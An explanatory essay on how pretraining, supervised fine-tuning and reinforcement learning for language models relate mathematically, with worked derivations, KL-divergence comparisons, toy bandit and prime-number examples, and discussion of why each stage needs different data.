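# Pretraining, Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning as One Family of Learning from Data, and Why Each Stage Needs Different Data

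## The three training stages, and what coverage and quality mean

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Developers usually train one in three stages. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict the next piece of text well across a vast, broad corpus, much of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of prediction on a far smaller set of prompts, each paired with a response that someone chose for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The model after pretraining is called the base model, and post-training is everything developers do to it afterwards.

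The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* illustrates what post-training changes. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of quiz questions are common on the web. After SFT, the same model answers that the capital is Paris.

### A language model as a policy

Software called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words: "learning" may be one token, or two, "learn" and "-ing". Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and Meta pretrained it on more than 15 trillion tokens of text, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. The model outputs one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens already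 written:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and *m* for the number of tokens. A three-token response with token probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. This product shrinks quickly as responses get longer. If a model gives every token of a 500-token answer a probability of 0.99, it produces that exact answer less than 1% of the time.

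The symbol π is borrowed from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the finished response as the trajectory. They add that this does not reduce language modelling to classical RL. Language is easier in one respect, because the state after a token is the old text with that token added, whereas a robot that steps forward may slip.

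### Two objectives

Pretraining and SFT maximise the average log-probability of recorded text:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Training on this objective raises the probability the model assigns to text that somebody has already written. The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum, so training can score each token separately. RL researchers call this behaviour cloning when the recorded actions come from an expert. In SFT the expert is whoever wrote the demonstrations, often a stronger model, while pretraining treats whoever wrote the corpus as the expert, including spammers.

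RL maximises something else, the expected reward of responses that the model itself samples:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The prompts come from a collection ρ. The reward *r* may come from a second model fitted to human preferences, or from a checker that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The text that the average runs over depends on θ because the model generates it, whereas the likelihood objective fits the model to fixed text.

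A toy case shows how far the two can disagree. A prompt asks for a prime number between 6 and 12. People in the dataset answer "7" or "11" about equally often, and 1% of them say "9", which is wrong. Compare two models, with reward 1 for a prime and 0 for "9":

| | "7" | "11" | "9" | Average log-probability of the recorded answers | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the dataset | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | −0.74 | 0.99 |
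| Spread-out model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | −1.10 | 0.67 |
| Concentrated model | 98% | 1% | 1% | −2.34 | 0.99 |

The spread-out model has a much better likelihood score, even though a third of its answers are wrong. Its expected reward is much lower than the concentrated model's, even though the concentrated model gives almost no probability to one good answer. A model that always output "7" would get full reward, but its likelihood score would be minus infinity.

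### What changes between pretraining and SFT

Pretraining and SFT use the same formula but differ in their data, the tokens they score and their starting point. Pretraining scores every token in a document, while SFT usually masks the prompt so that the model is trained only to produce answers, not users' questions. Pretraining starts from random parameters, and SFT starts from a model that already writes fluently.

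That last difference shows up in the training settings. The RLHF Book puts SFT learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment, at 10 to 100 times lower than those of pretraining. For OLMo 2, an open model, the peak rate fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. Its 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 1,024 sequences of up to 4,096 tokens per step in pretraining and 256 prompts per step in SFT. SFT makes small changes to a model that is already trained, which is one reason to doubt that its data must do the same job as pretraining data.

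Theorists often write both pretraining and SFT as learning from prompt–response pairs. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this, but acknowledges that the description fits SFT better because a pretraining corpus isn't divided into prompts and responses. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects SFT to RL by showing that, when the reward is sparse, SFT on selected responses maximises a lower bound on the RL objective.

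### On-policy and off-policy data

Zhao and colleagues sort post-training methods by where the responses came from. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model in its current state. Off-policy data are all other responses, including human demonstrations, a stronger model's solutions, and the model's own output from earlier in training. SFT normally uses off-policy data and RL normally uses on-policy data, though many methods mix the two.

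Off-policy data can show a model things it would almost never produce on its own. On-policy data focus training on the mistakes the model itself makes, including odd half-finished arguments that no human expert would write and that demonstrations therefore don't correct. This distinction is similar to the one between offline and online RL, but not identical. Offline means the dataset is fixed, and online means collection continues, so a team that keeps buying new human demonstrations is collecting data online but training off-policy.

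### Two directions of KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions *p* and *q*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. It averages over whichever distribution comes first, which is the target in forward KL and the model in reverse KL.

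In the prime-number case, with the dataset as target, the forward KL is 0.36 for the spread-out model and 1.59 for the concentrated one. The reverse KL is 0.91 for the spread-out model and 0.63 for the concentrated one, so the ranking flips. Forward KL penalizes a model for leaving out something the target does. If the model gives probability zero to a sentence in the corpus, the penalty is infinite, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the broad, permissive output of pretrained models to this. Reverse KL penalizes a model for doing what the target rarely does, and penalizes omissions only lightly. Forward KL is therefore usually called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

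Maximising likelihood is the same as minimising forward KL to the data, because the two differ only by a constant, the data's own randomness. (In the table, 1.10 is 0.36 plus 0.74.) The link between RL and reverse KL takes one more step. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, β times the KL divergence of the model from a reference model, usually the one that RL started from. The best policy under that penalised objective is

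$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising reverse KL to this π\*. So the target changes along with the direction. SFT aims at the demonstrators. Penalised RL aims at a reweighted copy of its own starting point, and a response with probability zero there still has probability zero after any reweighting.

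The labels can mislead about forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that RL forgot less than SFT in language models of up to 8 billion parameters, although one would expect a mode-seeking method to forget old skills faster. The paper looked for the reason in a simulation with one bell curve for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, it lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, as expected. When the model had two bell curves, it still lost 0.12 of the overlap under forward KL, while reverse KL moved the spare curve onto the new task and left the one covering old knowledge nearly unchanged. Real language models are presumably more like the two-curve case.

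The source of the data also doesn't determine the direction of KL. An experimenter can set the two separately in distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to match a larger one's token probabilities. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) compares two students that both trained on text they had begun themselves. The student trained with reverse KL reached about 45% on a mathematics test, then fell to about 36% during RL. The one trained with forward KL started RL near 40% and rose to about 45%. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) also found that direction mattered more than data source for pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten sampled answers is right. But on problems harder than those in training, on-policy data gave better results with either direction of KL.

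### Coverage of the data and coverage of the model

"Coverage" has two meanings in this literature, and arguments about data go wrong when they run together.

Data coverage is how much of the range of situations and responses that may matter later appears in a dataset. RL theory measures coverage with the concentrability coefficient, which compares the states and actions the best policy would visit with those in the data. An agent that can act in its environment can collect data to fill gaps in coverage. Pretraining uses a fixed dataset, so the model cannot do this. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes coverage in the fixed-dataset setting as "inherited, not constructed".

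Model coverage is whether the trained model gives good responses enough probability to appear in a feasible number of samples. If a correct proof has probability one in a thousand, a thousand samples will include it about 63% of the time. If the probability is one in a million, a thousand samples will include it only about 0.1% of the time, and RL, which can only reinforce what it samples, will rarely have a correct proof to reinforce.

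A model may not cover everything its training data cover. In the table above, the data cover "11" very well, but the concentrated model barely does. A model can also cover more than its data, since models generalise and can give decent probability to sentences that nobody has written. But Chen, Huang and colleagues point out that next-token prediction is unlikely to cover a task that the corpus itself does not cover. Their theory, which measures the share of the target's responses that a model makes at least *N* times too unlikely, therefore assumes that the corpus covers the task. A corpus can do so even if most of its answers are wrong, provided something can pick out the right ones later. Suppose 10% of its answers to some kind of question are right. A model that reproduced the corpus faithfully would be wrong nine times in ten, but twenty samples from it would still contain a right answer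 88% of the time.

### Quality for what purpose?

"High-quality data" has a meaning only relative to a use. In *What is data quality?*, Xie defines data as good if a model trained on them scores well on the tasks people want it for, given the same model and training procedure. Quality therefore belongs to a dataset as a whole rather than to single documents. For example, if the best page on the web exists in a million copies, a filter that picks the million highest-scoring pages will return only copies of that page.

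Working definitions of quality are narrower. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) uses the share of uncorrupted tokens as one possible measure and calls the choice of measure "application-dependent". Builders of pretraining corpora often train a classifier to distinguish a small set of approved documents from ordinary web text, then keep the highest-scoring pages, a procedure that *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) examines. Other classifiers learn to reproduce the grades that a language model gave pages for educational value. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested three of these by having a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information unchanged. Average scores rose on all three classifiers, and between 5% and just over 7% of pages, depending on the classifier, went from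 rejected to accepted, which shows that the scores partly reflect writing style.

Suppose a badly spelled forum thread about a broken boiler contains three wrong guesses and an insult before somebody finds the faulty valve. It is a terrible demonstration of how an assistant should answer, and SFT on it would teach the model to reply like that. In pretraining, where it is one document among billions, the thread is fairly informative because it records how boilers fail, how people without the vocabulary describe the failure, and which plausible diagnoses turn out wrong. Predicting it well takes some understanding of boilers and of people.

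In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with toxic text. They pretrained copies of a 1-billion-parameter model on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. With 4chan at 10% of the corpus, the base model's toxicity score rose from 41 to 50 out of 100. They then tried to detoxify both the clean model and the 4chan model. Weak steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from toxicity, lowered the clean model's score to 36 and the 4chan model's to 16. Training on preference pairs lowered the scores to 39 and 27, and SFT to 39 and 38. Their explanation is that a model needs to have seen toxicity to represent it distinctly, and a distinct representation is easier to suppress. The experiment covered only small models and one trait, and the benefit shrank when 4chan made up more of the corpus.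 Still, the same posts made the base model worse and most of the finished models better, so anyone scoring the quality of those posts has to specify which model the score is for.

Xie notes that during pretraining nobody knows everything the model will be used for, so practitioners worry that the corpus will be too narrow. In post-training, developers have particular behaviours in mind and pick data to bring them out. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* goes further, arguing that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies what the base model already contains. It acknowledges that fine-tuning can also teach new skills and that it is hard to tell when a skill is really new.

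The training objectives don't show why the three stages seem to need such different data. Pretraining and SFT maximise the same quantity, and RL adjusts the same policy over the same tokens. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) describes common practice as pretraining on huge, varied corpora, fine-tuning on small, excellent ones, and then returning to large scale for RL, where more feedback often helps more than cleaner feedback. The data therefore doesn't shift steadily from breadth to quality across the stages.

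## How supervised learning can be written as reinforcement learning

Two derivations connect SFT to RL. The first, a gradient identity, shows that every SFT step is exactly a step of an RL method with an unusual reward, but it applies only to the steps, not to any objective behind them. The second concerns objectives, and shows that SFT on data filtered for success raises a lower bound on the model's expected reward.

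### The gradient identity

Training moves a model's parameters along a gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. For a single prompt, the gradient of the expected reward *J* is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

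The middle step uses the rule ∇log π = ∇π / π. RL researchers call the result the policy gradient. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm built on it, samples responses from the model and raises the log-probability of each one in proportion to its reward.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, put the SFT gradient into the same form. Take one prompt *x* with one demonstrated response *y*\*. SFT follows the gradient of log π(*y*\* | *x*), and

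$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x) &= \sum_y \mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\cdot\mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

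The bracketed indicator equals 1 when *y* is the demonstrated response and 0 otherwise, so the sum over all responses still has only one nonzero term. Multiplying and dividing by the model's probability keeps the value the same and turns the sum into an average over the model's own samples. The last line is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for matching the expert exactly and 0 otherwise, multiplied by an extra factor of 1/π.

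That factor is an importance weight, a ratio of probabilities that lets us use samples from one distribution in place of samples from another. Here we use the model's samples in place of the expert's. If the expert's responses vary, with response *y* having probability π_E(*y* | *x*), the same steps produce the weight π_E/π_θ. This ratio is always defined because a language model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero.

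Nobody trains this way, because a model that gives each token of a 100-token demonstration a probability of 0.8 would produce the whole demonstration only about twice in ten billion samples. SFT gets the same average gradient by reading the demonstration from a file instead of sampling it. When the gradient is written with the expert's samples rather than the model's, the weight disappears, so *Distill Where You Fail* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as an off-policy policy gradient in which every token has an advantage of 1. An advantage is a reward minus a baseline, which is usually the reward the model typically gets. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the same description, with a reward of 1 and a baseline of 0.

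Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that the identity holds only if the weight is held fixed during differentiation. Suppose we instead treated "match divided by π" as a real reward and tried to maximise its expected value. The model produces *y*\* with probability π(*y*\*) and receives a reward of 1/π(*y*\*) when it does, so the expected value is 1 for every model and there is nothing to maximise. The SFT gradient therefore has the form of a policy gradient, but it isn't the gradient of this expected reward.

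### When the expert's answer has probability 0.01

Suppose the expert's answer is a single token, and the model gives it a probability of 0.01. Under plain RL with a match reward, *J* equals that probability, and its gradient is 0.01 times the gradient of log π. SFT follows the gradient of log π without the factor of 0.01, so its expected update is a hundred times larger. The gradient with respect to the token's raw score, from which the model computes its probability, is 0.99 for SFT and 0.0099 for plain RL. The gap narrows as the model learns, and at a probability of 0.9 the gradients are 0.10 and 0.09.

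RL also reinforces only what it samples. If an answer has probability 0.01, eight samples will all miss it about 92% of the time. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RL algorithm, compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, then divides the difference by the spread of the group's scores. With large groups, this division raises the expected update from 1% to about 10% of SFT's. But if every response in the group fails, as is common on hard problems, the update is zero. In Han and colleagues' set of 57,000 difficult mathematics problems, a small model failed all eight attempts on about 9,000. For such problems, their method uses SFT on correct solutions from a stronger model.

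SFT can teach a model to say something it almost never says, whether or not it is worth saying. As Li and colleagues note, a token may have low probability because the demonstration contains something new to the model, or because the demonstrator made a mistake and the model correctly assigned more probability to another token. SFT pushes the model toward the demonstrated token equally strongly in both cases, and the push is strongest for the least likely tokens. A rare typo in a demonstration therefore gets a stronger push than the ordinary words around it. This is a reason to keep demonstrations clean, regardless of how many there are.

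Wu and colleagues argue that 1/π makes the updates excessively large when the expert's answer is improbable, and that this instability helps explain why SFT often generalises worse than RL. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also describes exploding gradients. Li and colleagues disagree about the mechanism, because the probability of drawing the sample cancels the 1/π and the push on the raw score can never exceed 1. The size of the weight also depends on how one writes the identity. For the 100-token demonstration above, the weight is about five billion for the whole response, but 1.25 per token if one writes the identity token by token, and the SFT step is the same either way. SFT's updates are large compared with those of match-reward RL, but the identity doesn't show that they explode.

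With one correct response per prompt, the expected match reward is π(*y*\*), and SFT maximises its logarithm. For a single prompt, both objectives have the same best policy. Across prompts, their best policies can differ, because averaging logarithms penalises near-zero probabilities heavily. Suppose a model with limited capacity could give the right answers to two prompts probabilities of either 0.50 and 0.50, or 0.98 and 0.04. The uneven option scores slightly higher under match-reward RL, with an average of 0.51 against 0.50, but the even option scores much higher under SFT, with an average logarithm of −0.69 against −1.62.

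### When experts disagree

Suppose experts answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers A. SFT maximises

$$0.7\log p + 0.3\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/*p* = 0.3/(1−*p*), so *p* = 0.7. The model copies the split.

With a fixed reward instead, we draw an expert at random and give the model 1 if its answer matches the expert's and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is 0.7*p* + 0.3(1−*p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*, which is highest at *p* = 1. The best policy therefore always answers A and gets an expected reward of 0.70, while a policy that matches the experts' 70/30 split gets only 0.58.

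The SFT gradient can be a policy gradient and still end at 70/30 because its weight, which acts as the reward, changes as the model changes. In the form for varying experts, the weight is π_E/π_θ, so at 70/30 both answers have a weight of 1 and training favours neither. If the model drifts to 90/10, the weight on A falls to 0.78 and the weight on B rises to 3, and training pulls the model back. The less often the model gives an answer relative to the experts, the more SFT rewards that answer. In RL terms, this mode-covering behaviour of forward KL comes entirely from the changing reward.

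Training with a fixed reward can preserve variety if the objective also includes a term that favours it. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) describes RL with an added entropy term, which measures how spread out a policy is, and notes that this term promotes behaviour with several modes. In the example, an entropy weight of 0.47 makes 70/30 the best policy under the fixed match reward, but matching experts who split 60/40 would require a weight of 0.49. No single weight reproduces every split, whereas SFT reproduces them all without tuning.

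### The lower bound

The match reward asks only whether the model copied the expert. A developer would usually rather know whether the response was any good. Suppose an older policy, π_ref, produced a pile of responses, and somebody kept those that passed a test. The older policy could be the model before fine-tuning, a stronger model or a person. Let *R* be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Qin and Springenberg's *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* derives a bound for this case from the fact that *x* ≥ 1 + log *x* for every positive *x*. (The straight line touches the curve at *x* = 1 and lies above it everywhere else.) Leaving the prompt out of the notation,

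$$\begin{aligned}
J(\theta) &= \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,R(y)\Big]\\
&\ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\Big(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big)R(y)\Big]\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[R(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+C\\
&= c\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}^{+}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+C
\end{aligned}$$

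The first line uses importance sampling again, this time with samples from the older policy instead of the model. The inequality replaces the ratio of probabilities, which is *x* here, with something smaller. *C* collects the terms that don't depend on the model. *R* is 0 for every failure, so only the accepted responses 𝒟⁺ appear in the last line, and *c* is the share of responses that passed. The last line is the SFT objective on the filtered data, multiplied by a positive number, with a constant added. So SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the probability that the model passes the test.

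The derivation assumes that the model produces only responses that π_ref could also produce. If rewards are never negative, the bound holds without this assumption, because the missing responses could only add to *J*. The constant in the bound matters more than this assumption, but *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) omits it. The bound is still true without the constant, but it is nearly trivial for text, because the average log-probability is at most zero and the expected reward is at least zero.

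Zhu and colleagues also note that the inequality becomes an equality only when the ratio is 1. If π_ref is the model itself at the start of training, the bound is exact at first and loosens during training. An accepted response that has become ten times as likely as it was under π_ref contributes 10 to the true expression but only 3.3 to the bound. One that has become one-hundredth as likely contributes 0.01 to the true expression and −3.6 to the bound. SFT therefore rewards the model only slightly for concentrating on a favourite response, but penalises it heavily for dropping any response the filter accepted.

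### Two levers

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the drawback of a loose bound with a bandit, the simplest kind of RL problem, in which the agent makes one choice and the episode ends. Pulling the left lever succeeds half the time, and pulling the right lever always succeeds. The data come from a policy that picks a lever at random. Removing the failures leaves twice as many right pulls as left pulls. SFT on these data copies that proportion, so the trained policy pulls right two times in three and succeeds with probability 5/6, compared with 3/4 for the random policy. The best policy always pulls right and always succeeds.

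Working out the bound for several policies shows why SFT stops where it does:

| Probability of pulling right | True expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (starting policy) | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.67 | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| 0.90 | 0.950 | 0.642 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.114 |

The true reward keeps rising, but the bound peaks at two thirds and then falls sharply, because a policy that never pulls left would give zero probability to the left pulls in the accepted data. At the starting policy, the bound and the true reward have the same value and slope, so the first small step of SFT is exactly an RL step.

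*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that SFT on a model's valid responses has the same gradient direction as REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward. If the model generates *N* responses and *N*₊ of them are valid, REINFORCE averages over all *N*, but the invalid ones contribute zero. The REINFORCE gradient is therefore the SFT gradient on the valid responses times *N*₊/*N*, a positive number that affects only the step size. This holds exactly while the samples come from the current model. Mixing in valid responses from elsewhere adds importance-weighted terms.

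That suggests sampling again in the bandit example, this time from the new policy. This policy pulls right twice as often as left, and half the left pulls fail, so the filtered data now contain four right pulls for every left one. Training on these data and repeating the process gives eight to one. The probability of pulling right rises from 2/3 to 4/5 to 8/9, and the success rate from 5/6 to 9/10 to 17/18. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio et al., 2021) proved that a loop of this kind reaches the best policy if the learner can set the probability of each action in each situation separately. A language model can't do that because all its responses share the same parameters, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply.

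The loop can also be slow. If the left lever succeeded 90% of the time, ten rounds from a random start would raise the probability of pulling right to only about 74%. The loop also optimises whatever the filter tests. If a filter accepts every essay that scores above 60, it treats an essay scoring 61 the same as one scoring 95. Where graded scores exist, Qin and Springenberg set several thresholds and include a response once for each threshold it clears, so better responses appear more often in the training data.

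They also tighten the bound without collecting new data, by applying the inequality to π_θ/*q* instead of π_θ/π_ref, where *q* is a distribution the experimenter chooses, typically a slightly old copy of the model. Each accepted response then counts *q*/π_ref times. In the bandit, this weights the old pulls as if they had been drawn from *q*, and each time *q* is updated to match the model, the odds of pulling right double again. Qin and Springenberg warn that the weights can grow out of control and that the policy collapses onto one action, though in the bandit that is the correct result. They clip the weights to limit this. The method also requires each response's probability under π_ref. In their language-model experiment, a Google model had written the demonstrations. They had no access to its probabilities, so they used their own starting model's instead.

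### Earlier versions of the idea

Qin and Springenberg trace the bound to a 1997 paper in which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton used expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting statistical models, to do RL. They also credit reward-weighted regression, which Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal published in 2007; a related method that Jens Kober and Peters published in 2008; and a more general bound that Nicolas Le Roux published in 2016. Reward-weighted regression, which roboticists used well before anyone fine-tuned a chatbot, works like the loop above, except that it weights each sample by its reward instead of accepting or rejecting it.

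Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, turned the idea around. They asked what one would have to add to supervised learning to get RL. Taking the logarithm of the expected reward and introducing a data distribution *q* gives

$$\log J(\theta) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)R(y)}{q(y)}\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y)+\log R(y)-\log q(y)\big]$$

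because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. There are now two things to improve. With the data fixed, improving the policy means maximising the average of log π, which is behaviour cloning. With the policy fixed, improving the data means finding samples with high reward that stay close to what the policy already does. The best such distribution is proportional to the policy's probability times the reward, which in the bandit is exactly the filtered dataset. Many RL algorithms alternate between these steps, and Eysenbach and colleagues locate the difficulty in getting the good data. In SFT somebody else has already done that part.

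In text generation research, *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction* (Tan, Hu and colleagues, 2018) showed that maximum likelihood is a special case of RL with an entropy term. Its scheme also alternates between choosing a distribution over responses and fitting the model to it. Suppose the reward is 1 for an exact copy of the training example and minus infinity for anything else, and the term that keeps the distribution near the model is turned off. The chosen distribution then puts all its weight on the training example, and fitting the model to it is ordinary likelihood training. Other settings give other known methods. If near-copies also earn some reward, the scheme becomes training on randomly corrupted text, or on variants sampled according to a task score. If the model's own probabilities help decide which responses to try, it becomes a form of policy gradient.

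Wu and colleagues mention several unifications of this sort and argue that none had established a precise equivalence between the SFT gradient and an offline policy gradient. Their identity does state this equivalence unusually plainly, though its components are standard.

### Pretraining as the case without a filter

The gradient identity also applies to pretraining, with the same mathematics. The writer of each document is the expert, and the reward is 1 for the next token that writer typed. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats both pretraining and SFT as imitation learning. It also connects maximum likelihood to inverse RL, a family of methods for inferring a reward that would explain an expert's observed behaviour.

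The weight matters far more in pretraining than in SFT. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an untrained model gives the right next token a probability of about eight in a million, so the first expected updates from plain RL with a match reward would be about eight millionths the size of those from likelihood training.

The lower bound extends only in a formal sense. With no filter, every document in the corpus passes, so *R* is 1 for everything that writers produce. A model that writes only such text has an expected reward of exactly 1, however little of the corpus it can reproduce. Put *R* = 1 into the derivation, with the corpus as π_ref, and it becomes

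$$1 \;\ge\; 1 - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The left side cannot be improved any further. Everything the model learns in pretraining comes from closing the gap on the right, which is the forward KL divergence to the corpus. So if pretraining is "RL in which every recorded action is rewarded", what the model learns depends on which actions the corpus records and how often, and the reward adds no further information.

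Real pretraining corpora are filtered. When a team trains a classifier to remove bad web pages, the classifier serves as the reward in the bound, and pretraining on the remaining pages maximises a lower bound on the probability that the model's own text would pass the classifier. Passing the classifier is a plausible goal for a finished assistant's answers, but a strange one for a base model, which must also handle misspelled questions.

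Eysenbach and colleagues describe a robotics technique that helps explain why pretraining doesn't need a strict filter. If a robot is told to reach the table but ends up at the door, its path still shows how to reach the door, so the attempt becomes good data once its goal is relabeled. With enough different goals, every recorded attempt demonstrates how to reach one of them. In pretraining, the text before each token works a bit like a goal label. In the forum thread about the broken boiler, the insult is the correct continuation of the text before it, and learning to predict it needn't teach the model to answer a polite question rudely. The analogy is loose, since nobody labels web pages with their purpose and the model has to infer it. SFT has much less of this protection because its prompts resemble the ones the finished model will receive.

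### Is it more than a rewriting?

A sceptic can first point out that the gradient identity holds for any target, so it can't show that SFT shares the strengths of RL. If the demonstrations were random letters, every line of the derivation would still hold, and SFT on them would still be a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for matching the demonstration.

The reward is also unusual for RL because it depends on how probable the model makes the response, as well as on the response itself. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as entangled with the policy. The weighted reward for the expert's answer is 100 when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.01, 2 at a probability of 0.5, and 1 at certainty, though the answer is equally correct each time. As the 70/30 example shows, no fixed match reward reproduces what SFT does without an extra term. Tan and colleagues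 use a reward that depends only on the training example, so it doesn't change with the policy. But they remark that the 1 in their reward could be any number above minus infinity, so the reward carries no information beyond the instruction to copy.

Pretraining and SFT also lack exploration, because the dataset stays the same whatever the model does. In RL, the model's current behaviour determines what data it sees next, so it can find a solution that no demonstrator knew. Li and colleagues add that the identity doesn't introduce exploration even mathematically, because it averages over tokens the model might choose next, but the text before them is always the demonstrator's. If a model departs from its training text on 1% of tokens, 63% of its 100-token responses contain at least one departure, after which the model has to continue from text it wasn't trained to continue.

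SFT lowers the probability of alternative answers even without explicit negative examples, because probabilities must sum to 1 and raising the demonstrated answer lowers the others. Gan and colleagues' objection that SFT follows a single expert path and never compares it with alternatives is therefore only half right. In the earlier example of naming a prime between 6 and 12, suppose the model gives "7", "11" and "9" a probability of one third each. One demonstration of "7" pushes its raw score up by 0.67 and pushes "11" and "9" down by 0.33 each, even though "11" is also correct. RL with a checker that accepts primes would push "7" and "11" up by 0.11 each and "9" down by 0.22. But averaged over a whole dataset in which people say "7" and "11" equally often and "9" hardly ever, the SFT pushes are +0.16, +0.16 and −0.32, which is almost the same direction as RL's.

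So SFT can learn that "9" is wrong without anyone marking it wrong, but only because the demonstrations include both right answers, "7" and "11". If all the demonstrators had said "7", SFT would have kept pushing "11" down. RL gets its comparisons from a grader, but likelihood training has to get them from variety in the data. The equivalence therefore implies that likelihood training needs broad data in a way that RL doesn't.

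Some researchers define RL by the features that supervised learning lacks. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term only for online RL, in which the model learns from its own generations, though it acknowledges that offline RL exists. On this view, SFT on human demonstrations is only imitation. Repeated SFT on a model's own best responses is a borderline case, which many of these researchers are willing to call RL.

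A stricter version of the view requires credit assignment over time, which means working out which earlier decisions led to a good outcome. For example, a delivery firm might have records of three trips. One driver went from the depot over the bridge and got stuck in the market. Another took the ring road from the depot and arrived a little late. A third started at the bridge, took the tunnel and arrived early. Nobody drove from the depot over the bridge and then through the tunnel. A method that estimates the value of each place can find that this route is the best, but a method that copies the best complete trip from the depot will take the ring road.

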